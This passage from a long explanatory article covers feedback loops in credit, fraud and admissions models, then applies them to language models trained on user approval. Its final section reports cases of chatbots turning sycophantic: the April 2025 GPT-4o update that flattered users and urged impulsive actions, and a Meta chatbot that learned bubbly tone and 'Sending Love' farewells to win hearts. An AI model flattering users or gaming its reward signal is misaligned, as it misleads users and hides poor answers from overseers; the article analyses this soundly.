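| Payment history | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| Time at address | 0.06 | 0.16 |

Payment history is by far the better predictor, but the two features look equally good among approved applicants. The lender has rejected everyone with a poor payment history, so repayment rates in the remaining groups differ by 10 points instead of 40. The lender didn't select on the weaker feature, so that feature looks better than it did.

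An analyst who retrains on these borrowers and wants a simpler model has no reason to keep payment history rather than time at address. If the next model used only time at address and approved all 500 long-term residents, 25% of them would default, up from 15% of current borrowers. Most lenders would avoid this mistake by keeping both features. But the more heavily a model relies on one predictor, the less that predictor varies among the people it approves, and the less useful it appears at the next retraining.

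### When approvals are loosened

Now suppose the lender keeps payment history and decides to approve anyone with at least a 55% chance of repaying. It should approve all but the worst group, but its model has outcomes only for the best two, which had four and nine good payers for every defaulter. A logistic regression on payment history fits both groups perfectly by multiplying the odds of repaying by 2.25 from one group to the next. For the other groups, it keeps dividing the odds by 2.25 at each step down.

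| Payment group | True repayment rate | Model's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best | 90% | 90% |
| Second | 80% | 80% |
| Third | 70% | 64% |
| Fourth | 60% | 44% |
| Worst | 50% | 26% |

The model correctly approves the third group but rejects the fourth, whose members it underrates by 16 points. A test on past borrowers does not reveal this error, because the model's estimates for them are exactly right. The applicants have not changed, but the lender now relies on scores for people unlike any in the training data.

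Retraining won't correct this estimate, because the lender gets no outcomes for a group it rejects. A lender that plans to loosen its rule should therefore first approve some people at random from the groups it wants to include.

Even a well-made replacement model can seem to get worse in its first year, because it approves some people the old model rejected and rejects some the old model approved. Wang cites a method by Kritzinger and van Vuuren (2019) that adjusts for these swaps, so that the lender can compare the new model's results with its results during development.

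### Drift in real card payments

Lucas, Portier and colleagues (2019), in *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection*, measured how in-store credit card purchases by people in Belgium changed over the 92 days from March to May 2015. For each pair of days, the researchers trained a classifier on 20,000 payments from each day, then tested whether it could identify which day other payments came from. They considered the two days alike if the classifier did no better than guessing, and different if it did well.

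When the researchers grouped similar days, the four types matched the calendar almost perfectly. They were working days; Saturdays and most Fridays; Sundays and public holidays; and weekdays in the school holidays. A bank that compared a Sunday with the previous Thursday would find a large population change that would be gone by Monday, so it makes more sense to compare Sundays with earlier Sundays.

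Lucas and colleagues found that adding the type of day to a fraud model hardly improved it. Across five separate test weeks, the model's average score on a measure that combines precision and recall rose from 0.199 to 0.204, but the addition lowered the score in two of the weeks. The researchers suspect that even this gain could disappear in a model with better features. Their method only measures changes in $P(X)$, so it doesn't show whether the fraud itself changed.

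More recently, *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) did find a decline in performance. Over four periods, an unchanged fraud model's F1 score, another combination of precision and recall, fell from 0.27 to 0.20. The score dropped most when the share of fraud fell from 3.49% to 3.13%. Rarer fraud lowers precision even if the model is just as good at detecting fraud, so the lower base rate may explain part of the decline. Retrained models did better in every period but also declined, which suggests that the later fraud was harder for any model to detect.

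### What to watch while outcomes are missing

An organisation can't measure concept drift directly until outcomes arrive. In a Mastercard paper, *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels*, Sethi, Gupta and colleagues (2025) put the label delay for fraud at one to six months and call this the "blind period". Fraud rates for the latest payments can also look lower than the final rates because many disputes haven't come in yet, as Mao and colleagues found at Microsoft.

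*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) reviews the signals an organisation can use in the meantime. The table covers the main ones and adds random audits, in which the organisation establishes the truth about a random sample of recent cases.

| Signal | When it is available | When it misleads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distribution of scores and features | The same day | Only $P(Y \mid X)$ changes, or the change is harmless |
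| Disagreement between two models | The same day | Both models learned from the same outdated records |
| Rates of overrides and complaints | Days to weeks | Staff or policies change, or reviewers defer to the score |
| Early outcomes, such as a missed first payment | Weeks | Early outcomes no longer resemble later ones |
| Random audits | When the true outcome is known | The sample is too small or too old |

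Solozobov tested what the same-day signals can detect in 590,540 online payments, using the first 30 days as a reference for five later periods. When Solozobov added noise to three features, a combination of score, feature and uncertainty measures departed from normal in all five periods. In another test, Solozobov left the features unchanged but relabelled more and more frauds as honest payments, until the recorded fraud rate fell to 0.2%. The combined measure didn't react in any period, because it depends only on the features and the model, and neither had changed. Solozobov didn't test override rates or early outcomes, which might have revealed the change.

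Early outcomes need to be adjusted for the time since the payment. Suppose 40% of fraud reports usually arrive within 30 days of the payment. If a site has 24 reports after 30 days, it should expect about 60 in the end and compare that figure with the totals for earlier months. The estimate will be too low if cardholders have become slower to report fraud. *Mind the Gap* describes how Meta uses early signals as substitute labels in its systems for predicting who won't pay. The substitutes are noisier than the final outcomes but more up to date, and using them increased revenue in a trial with live users.

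Override rates reveal little if most reviewers follow the score, as many people did in the résumé experiment.

Sethi and colleagues suggest training a second model to predict the first one's mistakes. The second model is trained on data from after the first model's training period, so it can learn the kinds of mistake that appear as a model ages. On two sets of Mastercard data, it detected declining performance better than standard drift tests did. But because it learned from past mistakes, both models would probably miss a new type of fraud that looks just like honest purchases. In one of the datasets, banks had declined about half of the payments, so their true outcomes are missing.

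Watching only the cases with the highest scores can mislead, even though they are few and include most of the suspected fraud. *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) points out that a new model puts different payments in the top 1%, so a change in that group may come from the model rather than from the fraud. But averages over all payments can hide a change. In the same study, the features behind the model's scores shifted almost five times as much for fraudulent payments as for payments overall.

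### How much fresh evidence justifies automation

Random audits are the only signal in the table that measures current mistakes directly. Deng (2026) asks in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* how many audits a fraud team needs before it lets a model approve or block payments without an analyst. Deng first proves that old outcomes and current scores are never enough. The outcomes of payments the model approves today are still unknown, so the team's records would be the same whether those payments were all honest or all fraudulent. Any guarantee therefore needs an assumption about how fast the risk can change.

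In Deng's framework, the team audits each payment with a known probability. It may approve payments below a certain score automatically if

$$U + L \cdot \bar{a} \leq \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable share of fraud among them, $U$ is an upper confidence bound on that share from completed audits, $\bar{a}$ is the average age of the audits, and $L$ is the fastest rise in fraud per day that the team wants to allow for. Payments that don't meet the condition go to an analyst.

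The number of audits a team needs depends heavily on the fraud rate it sets as its limit. Suppose the limit is 2%, the team wants 95% confidence, and its audits find no fraud. If the audits are completely fresh, it needs 149, because with 2% fraud the chance of 149 clean audits in a row is just under 5%. If the audits are old enough that the allowance for their age uses up half the limit, it needs 299. With fresh audits and a limit of 0.1%, it needs 2,995. These figures are for a single test, and a team that checks many cut-offs every day needs more.

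Deng applied the framework to the online payment data that Solozobov used, with simulated audits and delays. On one day, the team had 6,643 completed audits with an average age of 15 days, and 85 of them had found fraud. The upper bound on the fraud rate was 1.906%, just within the 2% limit, so the model could approve 2,777 payments by itself. Analysts decided the other 490 and audited 308 of the payments the model had approved. Later, 1.48% of the automatic approvals proved fraudulent.

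That decision assumed no change since the audits. Spread over 15 days, the margin of 0.094 percentage points allows fraud to rise by only about 0.006 points a day. Over the whole test period, the model handled 84% of payments automatically with no allowance for change, 53% with an allowance of 0.02 points a day, and 5% with an allowance of 0.05 points a day.

More auditing reduced the analysts' work only up to a point. When the team audited 5% of payments, analysts had to review 27% of all payments, because there was often too little evidence to automate the decision. Their share fell to 23% when the team audited 10%, but rose to 38% at 30%, because the audits themselves took so much time. Delayed labels also reduced automation, from 75% of transactions in a blockchain dataset when labels were immediate to 42% when they arrived seven time steps late.

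The weakest part of the framework is $L$, because a team that sets it too low can approve far too much fraud. In a simulation where the true risk was just above the limit, the framework wrongly allowed automation in up to 4% of trials when $L$ was set correctly, up to 61% when it was half the correct value, and nearly all when it was zero. Deng also tried to estimate a realistic value from the audits in the development data, but these were so sparse that the typical upper bound on past change was 8 to 16 times the fraud limit, which would rule out any automation. The team therefore has to choose $L$ as a matter of policy, before it looks at the audit results.

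## Choosing which records to retrain on and how often

When applicants or their outcomes have changed, an organisation has to decide how many of its old records to use for retraining. Those records may reflect economic conditions that have since changed. But they may also be the only records of a group that the organisation has stopped approving, and without them it has no evidence against its current rejections.

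### How far back to go

The simplest choice is to train on all past records. A sliding window keeps only recent records, such as those from the last three years. An ensemble averages the scores of several models, each trained on a different period.

A longer history reduces random error but adds error from outdated records. Suppose a lender gets 100 outcomes a month for one type of borrower. These borrowers' default rate has been rising by 0.2 percentage points a month and is now 10%. The lender estimates the current rate by averaging the outcomes in its training window. The table gives the typical errors in percentage points.

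| Window | Random error | Error from old records | Combined error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 3.0 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| 7 months | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 36 months | 0.4 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

Seven months is the best window here. A lender with fewer borrowers or slower change would need a longer one. If outcomes arrive a year late, the error stays above 3 points whatever window the lender picks, because even its newest outcome is a year old.

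In experiments, no single window length worked best in every case. In *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2024), the best window was long for stable data and short for house prices in Dubai. *PDx* (2025), a study of digital lending, compared rolling windows with histories that had a fixed starting date, and each produced the best model in some cases. In *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026), an anomaly detector adapted to a sudden change more slowly with a window of 2,000 observations than with one of 100, but ended up more accurate. The study therefore combined models with windows of different lengths.

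*A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2023) gives a rule for choosing the window from the data. Let $\hat\theta_k$ be the model fitted on the last $k$ periods, and let $f_i(\theta)$ be a model's average loss over the last $i$ periods. A window of length $k$ is acceptable if, for every shorter window $i$,

$$f_i(\hat\theta_k) - f_i(\hat\theta_i) \leq \tau_i$$

where $\tau_i$ allows for chance. In words, the model with the longer memory must do nearly as well on recent data as a model fitted to that recent data alone. The organisation then uses the longest acceptable window. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) applies the same rule to financial risk.

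Tests of training windows can use loan outcomes that a lender would not yet have. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* trains a model on loans issued between 2012 and 2014 and tests it on loans from 2015. At the start of 2015, many of the loans from late 2014 would still have been running, so a lender would not have known their final outcomes.

### When a window drops a group's last records

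Suppose an employer hired 50 people from group B in 2022, and 35 of them did well. In 2023 it raised the minimum predicted chance of success it required from 50% to 75%, and it has hired nobody from B since. In 2026 it lowers the minimum to 50% again.

A model trained on all history gives B a score of 0.70 and approves its members. With a three-year window, the training data contain nobody from B, so the model bases the score on other applicants with similar files. If that score is 0.45, the employer rejects everyone from B, and no new outcomes will correct the mistake. An ensemble with one model for each year from 2022 to 2025 would average one score of 0.70 and three of 0.45, which gives 0.51. That is just high enough for approval, but the average would fall below the threshold after a few more years without outcomes from B.

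Dropping old records can also help a group. If B's only records were two successes out of five, as in the earlier lock-in example, dropping them would give its members another chance, provided that similar applicants had done well. In both cases, though, B's score no longer depends on how anyone from B performed.

The rule for choosing the longest acceptable window doesn't protect B, because it compares models on recent outcomes and B has none. An employer can instead keep each group's latest outcomes, however old, and approve a few of the group's applicants at random to check whether outcomes have changed.

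### How often to retrain

An organisation can retrain whenever new labels arrive, which suits gradual change, or after a test detects a change, which suits abrupt change. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues call these passive and active updating in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), a study of credit scoring in Kenya, describes one large bank that updated its models every month and another lender that updated less regularly and relied more on its assumptions about borrowers' psychology.

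Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, treat the schedule as a question of cost. Over $T$ periods with $R$ retrainings, the total is

$$C = eN\left(\alpha R + \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{c}{eN}$$

where $N$ is the number of decisions per period, $e$ the cost of a mistake, $c$ the cost of retraining, and $p_t$ the error rate of the model in use.

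Say a payment site makes 10,000 decisions a month, each mistake costs $100, and the error rate rises by 0.1 percentage points for each month since the last training. If retraining costs $30,000, including staff time and checks, the cheapest regular schedule is to retrain every eight months. Retraining and the additional mistakes then cost about $7,250 a month, compared with $30,000 for monthly retraining. If retraining costs the site only $500, it should retrain every month.

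A drift test doesn't account for these costs. With enough data, it could detect the small rise and trigger retraining every month. Regol and colleagues found that methods based on drift tests retrain far too often when retraining is expensive. Their method forecasts the error rates of the current model and possible replacements, and uses the uncertainty in those forecasts to decide whether to retrain. It beat the alternatives on seven datasets.

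They also prove that the best schedule has at most $T - \sqrt{\alpha/L}$ retrainings, where $L$ is the largest difference in error rate between models trained one period apart. In the example, $\alpha$ is 0.03 and $L$ is 0.001, so the limit for a year is six retrainings. The best schedule there has only one, so the limit is mainly useful for ruling out retraining when it is below one.

The gain from newer records can be small. In the last period studied in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, the best retrained fraud model had an F1 score of 0.22, compared with 0.20 for the original model.

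### Fast and slow labels in card fraud

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested a retraining method on more than 75 million online card payments from Europe. The payments covered 432 days between September 2013 and May 2015, and about 0.2% were fraudulent. A model ranked each day's payments by risk, and investigators could check the 100 riskiest cards by calling the cardholders.

These calls produced labels quickly, but only for a tiny share of payments. For the rest, the bank had to wait for cardholders to dispute them, and after a certain time it counted undisputed payments as genuine. The main experiments assume that these slow labels arrive after a week.

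According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), late labels make a performance estimate out of date but don't bias it, as long as neither the delay nor the choice of labelled cases depends on the model or the outcome. If either does, the estimate is biased. The investigators' labels produce a biased estimate because the model chose which cards they checked.

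Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained one model on 15 days of investigators' labels and another on eight days of slow labels, and gave each payment the average of the two scores:

$$P(\text{fraud} \mid x) = \tfrac{1}{2} P_{\text{fast}}(\text{fraud} \mid x) + \tfrac{1}{2} P_{\text{slow}}(\text{fraud} \mid x)$$

The main reason to keep the models separate is that the slow labels would far outnumber the fast ones in a pooled training set. The later dataset has about 185,000 payments a day, so eight days of slow labels amount to roughly 1.5 million, while the fast labels come from 100 cards a day. Fraud also makes up a much larger share of the fast labels. Averaging the two models' scores puts a payment at the top of the list only if both scores are very high.

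| Training labels | Fraud among top 100 payments, 2013 | Fraud among top 100 payments, 2014–15 | Fraud among checked cards, 2014–15 | AUC, 2014–15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two models, averaged | 75% | 77% | 37% | 0.94 |
| Fast labels only | 73% | 73% | 32% | 0.87 |
| Fast and slow labels pooled | 54% | 61% | 25% | 0.91 |
| Slow labels only | 50% | 57% | 25% | 0.94 |
| Every label from the past week | 58% | 63% | 30% | 0.96 |

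The last row is an ideal that no bank could achieve, since it assumes that investigators label every payment at once. The averaged models still found more fraud at the top of the list than the ideal model did. The ideal model ranked payments better overall, but most of its training data were ordinary purchases, which have little in common with the most suspicious ones. The figures for cards are lower because one stolen card often accounts for several fraudulent payments.

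An ensemble version, with eight models for eight days of slow labels and one for the fast labels, did better when the fast labels had more weight. When all nine models had equal weight, 66% of the top payments in 2014–15 were fraudulent. This rose to 77% when the fast-label model had half the total weight.

The choice of labels mattered more than daily updating. In a test with a 15-day delay, a model that was never updated found 23 fraudulent cards per 100 checks in 2014–15, one updated daily with slow labels found 24, and the averaged models found 38. In 2013 the figures were 20, 24 and 38.

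### Correcting for selection made the alerts worse

Because the model had selected which payments got fast labels, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried inverse probability weighting, which gives a payment less weight the more likely it was to get a fast label. With this weighting, the share of fraud among the fast model's top payments fell from 73% to 68% in 2014–15 and from 73% to 59% in 2013.

The researchers think weighting failed because the payments most likely to be checked were also the most likely to be fraudulent. The weights therefore reduced the influence of the cases from which the model could learn most about the top of the list. When the researchers instead selected labelled cases at random from payments above €500, weighting helped. The software may also have contributed to the failure, because the weighted model used a different type of random forest.

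This doesn't contradict Stripe's use of weights, which restored fraud that blocking had removed from the data. Here, the weights reduced the share of fraud in data meant to identify it. They also couldn't represent payments that had no chance of being checked.

Slow labels eventually arrive for authorised payments whether or not the model flagged them, so the averaged models can use them to correct what the fast model gets wrong. A lender lacks this safeguard because rejected loan applicants never get a slow label.

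### Random checks and assumed labels

Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018), in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, asked whether investigators should use some of their 100 daily checks for exploration. They used 12 million payments from 60 days. One strategy, checking the 95 riskiest payments and five random ones, did significantly worse than checking the 100 riskiest.

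At a fraud rate of 0.2%, five random checks a day would find an average of 0.6 frauds in 60 days, so the model could learn almost nothing about fraud from them. Checking payments with uncertain model predictions didn't improve on the ordinary strategy either.

A method that needed no extra checks worked better. Each day, the researchers added 1,000 random unchecked payments to the training data and labelled them all as genuine, since only about two would have been fraudulent. This raised precision among the top 100 payments by 5.84%, and by 3.21% when they counted cards instead of payments. The gain was largest when the added payments made up 2% of the day's total, and adding too many reduced it. Removing the investigators' false alarms from the training data made the results worse.

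The assumption works because it is almost always right, unlike the assumption in the Monedo study that every rejected loan applicant would default.

Random checks are still useful for measuring risk, as in Deng's audits, even if they do little to improve a model's ranking.

### Retraining on the model's own labels

When outcomes are slow or expensive to observe, an organisation may let its model label new cases and then retrain on those labels. *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (Xie and Zhang, 2024) analyses what happens if applicants also adapt to the model. *Risk, Data, Alignment* reports an example of such adaptation from a Kenyan bank, where a data scientist said that customers had learned to raise their credit limits by using their accounts more.

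In Xie and Zhang's main example, a college admits students every year. Each round has these steps:

1. New applicants see last year's model and improve their features if admission is worth the effort.
2. The current model accepts or rejects them.
3. The college adds $N$ applicants to its training data, with the model's decisions as their labels.
4. It also adds $K$ people labelled by staff, and fits the next model on everything so far.

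The improvements are genuine, so raising a feature also makes an applicant more likely to be qualified. Staff label people from the original population, who haven't adapted to any model, and the quality of the staff's labels stays the same. The theory also assumes that the model can fit its training data perfectly and that higher feature values always mean a better chance of being qualified.

Under these assumptions, the acceptance rate rises in every round. Suppose the training data contain two qualified and two unqualified people. Four new applicants improve enough for the model to accept them all, although only three are truly qualified. The college records all four as qualified, and staff label two more people, one qualified and one unqualified. Seven of the ten labels are now positive, up from two of four, so the next model accepts a larger share of applicants.

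If $K/N$ is below some threshold, the model eventually accepts everyone. The threshold depends on the population and is hard to calculate. In the experiments with $K=100$ and $N=2{,}000$, a ratio of 5%, acceptance tended towards 100% on several datasets.

The share of applicants who are truly qualified can fall as the acceptance rate rises. As admission gets easier, fewer people need to improve to get in, and they need to improve by less. Xie and Zhang prove that, under certain conditions on the population, the share falls after the first round of adaptation but never drops below its level before anyone adapted. It also fell in experiments on simulated and credit data that didn't meet those conditions. The gap between the acceptance rate and the qualified share keeps growing if the staff's labels are unbiased or too generous, but may shrink at first if they are too strict.

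This is the reverse of the lock-in described earlier, because the college records every acceptance as a success and so learns nothing from the applicants who fail.

To fix this, Xie and Zhang draw the label at random using the model's estimated probability. An applicant with an estimated 60% chance of being qualified gets a positive label with probability 0.6, rather than every time. This removes the upward push and stabilises the process, but it doesn't correct any bias in the staff's labels. If the staff underrate one of two otherwise identical groups, the gap in acceptance stays the same from round to round.

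### Fairness constraints in every round

Xie and Zhang also study a college that sets separate cut-offs for two groups in each round to equalize their acceptance rates. They call a group disadvantaged if it would have the lower acceptance rate without this constraint. They prove that, in some populations, the disadvantaged group overtakes the other without the constraint. With the constraint, it remains disadvantaged if its members know the cut-off accurately enough.

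Applicants improve just enough to clear the cut-off they face. If the constraint lowers the group's cut-off from 70 to 60, many of its members will aim for 60 and would fail if the college went back to 70.

The result does not show that fairness constraints harm the group, since both groups have the same actual acceptance rate in every round under the constraint. It shows that the group keeps depending on the constraint when it could otherwise have overtaken the other group. The proof does not establish how often that would happen.

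### When repeated retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general theory of models that change their own data. Let $D(\theta)$ be the distribution of the data when the organisation uses a model with parameters $\theta$, and let $\ell(z;\theta)$ be the model's loss on a record $z$. Each retraining picks the best model for the data that the previous one produced:

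$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta \; E_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

A model is performatively stable if retraining on its own data returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit, $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss rises around its minimum, and $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change. The data must react weakly enough to the model that each retraining changes the model less than the last. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$.

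Suppose a lender charges a group more interest when its predicted default rate $\theta$ is higher, and the higher payments push the group's actual default rate to $0.08 + 0.2\theta$. If the lender retrains with squared loss, its prediction settles at 10%, and each retraining multiplies the remaining gap by a factor of 0.2. A lender that starts with a prediction of 20% will predict 12%, then 10.4%, then 10.08%.

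If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Approval cut-offs are a common cause, because a tiny change in a score can reverse the decision. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, mention schools that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cut-off. In an extreme case, every student graduates with help and none does without it. If the model predicts 0%, all the students get help and graduate. The next model then predicts 100%, so nobody gets help and nobody graduates, and the predictions alternate forever.

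If the school trains on all past years instead of only the last one, its predictions become 0%, 100%, 50%, 67%, 50% and 60%, and they keep getting closer to 50%. Farina and Perdomo prove that, under many common training methods, a random mixture of successive models becomes stable however the population reacts. This means that no single model would have predicted better on the data the mixture produced. In the school example, half of the year groups still get no help under a stable mixture.

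The world also changes for reasons unrelated to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if a share $a$ of the data is independent of the model, the condition loosens to $\varepsilon < \gamma/((1-a)\beta)$. But outside changes can also shift the stable model, so retraining may have to track a model that keeps changing.

### Why a stable model can be a bad one

In the interest-rate example, the stable prediction of 10% exactly matches the default rate, but a fifth of those defaults happen only because the prediction leads to higher interest.

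A stable model can even be the worst one available. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, prove this with a short example, which has a natural reading in lending. Let $\theta$ be the amount of credit a lender offers to a group, on a scale from 0 to 1. The return per unit of credit is $z = 0.75\theta$, because the group's businesses do better when more credit is available. The lender's profit is

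$$z\theta - \tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2 = 0.25\,\theta^2$$

so it should lend the maximum and earn 0.25. But when the lender retrains, it treats the latest return as fixed. At $z=0.75$, the best amount appears to be $\theta = 0.75$, with a predicted profit of 0.28. After the cut, the return falls to 0.56 and the profit to 0.14. The lender then cuts its credit to 0.56, and continues until it lends nothing and earns nothing. That is the only stable model, and retraining reaches it because $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is 0.75, which is less than 1. In this example, retraining leads to the worst model whenever the factor is between 0.5 and 1.

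Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models are close together when the data react weakly to the model. Under their conditions, the distance between them is at most $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$, where $L_z$ limits how fast the loss changes with the data. If the data react strongly, this bound may be too loose to be useful.

A locked-in model is also stable. When group B's score of 0.40 kept its members out, every retraining produced the same score. An organisation therefore can't conclude that its model is right just because the model has stopped changing.

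### A retraining procedure

An organisation can combine these results with the earlier checks in the following order:

1. It sorts its new records by origin: outcomes of ordinary approvals, outcomes of random approvals, reviewers' judgments made without seeing the score, and the model's own labels. It leaves out the model's labels or draws them at random from the estimated probabilities.
2. It counts the outcomes for each group and period, and keeps the latest outcomes of any group that would otherwise drop out of the window.
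3. Before fitting anything, it sets aside some recent random approvals for the final test.
4. It fits candidate models on different windows, along with an ensemble, and chooses one using other data.
5. It compares the chosen model with the current one on the applicants about whom they disagree.
6. If the new model passes, the organisation uses it for a random share of cases first and compares the results with the forecast.
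7. It keeps the old model available and writes down in advance what would make it withdraw the new one.

For the comparison in step 5, suppose a lender's new model would reject 280 people whom the current model approved, and 70 of them (25%) defaulted. The new model would also approve some people whom the current model rejects. The lender gave test loans to a random 100 of these, and 12 defaulted. The default rates differ by 13 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8, so the new model chooses better. With only 25 test loans and three defaults, the margin would be about 14 points, and the lender should keep the current model until it has more evidence.

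The lender should repeat the comparison for each group and require stronger evidence before it shuts a group out, because wrongful rejections will stay hidden afterwards. It also needs to confirm that the failure rate among all approved applicants stays within its limit. Deng's condition from the previous section checks this by adding an allowance for the age of the audits to the upper bound on the failure rate. A new model has to meet the condition itself. When Deng replaced a scoring model with a simpler one on the same online payments, the share of decisions that could be automated fell from 84% to 36%.

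The limited release in step 6 can reveal problems that past data can't, such as staff who handle the new scores differently. It may still miss applicant reactions like those in the credit example, since people have little reason to adapt to a model used in few cases. The lender should therefore compare forecasts with results again after the full release.

The new model should stop deciding cases alone if the upper bound plus the allowance exceeds the limit, or if approvals keep rising while outcomes and independent reviews show no improvement among applicants. Cases then go to human reviewers. The old model can return only if it passes the same test on current data, because it is also out of date.

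Each organisation has to set its own trigger because the same setting can have different effects on different data. Deng tested an allowance for change that was supposed to send every case to reviewers. It did so on three datasets, but on simulated bank account applications it left 99% of decisions automatic.

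## Applying the same checks to AI models trained on user approval

Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, also train on approvals. A user taps a thumbs-up, a paid rater picks the better of two answers, or a programmer accepts a suggested line of code, and the developer uses these choices to change what the model writes next. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, set out the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. One retraining round runs like this:

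1. The language model writes two answers to each of many prompts.
2. Raters mark the answer they prefer.
3. The developer fits a reward model, which gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $R(x,y)$, so that the scores predict the ratings.
4. The developer trains the language model to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving far from the model it started from.
5. The changed model writes new answers, and people rate those.

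The scores usually predict ratings through the formula

$$P(y_0 \text{ preferred to } y_1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_0)}}$$

In this loop, the reward model is the selection model, the answers are the applicants, and a rating is an approval. The main difference from lending is in step 4. A lender's model selects from whoever applies, whereas here each round of training changes the language model that writes the answers. Every round therefore shifts the population towards answers that the reward model scores highly, including those it scores too highly.

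A slight bias among raters can become a large one in the model. In an ideal version of step 4, training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by $e^{\Delta R/\beta}$, where $\Delta R$ is the gap between their scores and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely at the start, but one flatters the user, and raters pick it 52.5% of the time. The gap in scores is then 0.1. If $\beta$ is also 0.1, the odds become 2.7 to 1, and the model gives the flattering answer 73% of the time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the same process for a bias caused by a systematic shift in the raters' state.

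Fresh ratings won't correct this bias, because they can only correct errors in the reward model's predictions of what raters like, and here those predictions are accurate.

### When approval is both the label and the test

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday, 27 April, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

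The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and gives no figures, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed.

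The tests before release also relied on user approval. OpenAI gave the model to a small group of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and their usage patterns. The users seemed to like it. Offline tests also looked good, but none of those that could delay a release measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. Similarly, the St George's program was built to copy the assessors, and its close agreement with them had reassured administrators that it worked well.

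The problem became clear after two days of monitoring the full release, which included looking at user feedback. Users' reactions therefore helped both to cause the fault and to reveal it, although OpenAI doesn't say which reactions changed its mind. It has since promised to test for flattery before each release and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when user tests look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help with advice people come to regret, but long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval.

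*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment at Meta, in which researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would put a heart on a message. Only about 0.1% of messages get one. The researchers labelled these 1 and everything else 0, so an answer that a user liked but didn't heart got the same label as one the user hated. This resembles counting every rejected applicant as a failure, and it has a similar effect on a category that rarely gets a chance to succeed. Users seldom put hearts on refusals, so the reward model gave low scores to refusals even when the chatbot was right to refuse. Filtering the training data did little to correct this.

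Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight they gave to predicted hearts, and tested each on at least a million live prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Safety score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | Slightly lower | Lower |
| 0.3 | +28% | Lower still | About as low |

If the starting rate was near 0.1%, a rise of 28% means about three more hearts per 10,000 messages. The training achieved this by making the chatbot's tone more positive and bubbly in general. When the researchers trained too heavily for hearts, the chatbot also began to end conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Users often leave a heart as they say goodbye, so the farewell probably attracted hearts without improving the answer before it.

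Across ten earlier chatbot versions, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live use. This doesn't show that hearts are a good aim. It also doesn't show how accurate the scores are for a model that has learned to raise them, because none of the ten versions had trained directly on hearts.

Another Meta team relied less on users' reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger chats. The team found user signals too noisy for the main reward, so they used the preferences of trained annotators. They also filtered out pairs of answers that differed greatly in length or number of emojis, to keep the reward model from learning to judge answers by either. Seven of the eight versions they released increased engagement in week-long tests, and one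 of them raised a measure of engagement depth by 19.4%.

These changes made the label cleaner, but annotators still ranked answers by how engaging they were, and the tests also measured engagement. The clearest evidence of improvement comes from a separate task, in which annotators checked answers against a written description of the character. The share of answers that broke the instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%.

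### Answers that escape a rating

Language models have their own version of the lender's missing outcomes, because nobody can approve or reject an answer that the model didn't show.

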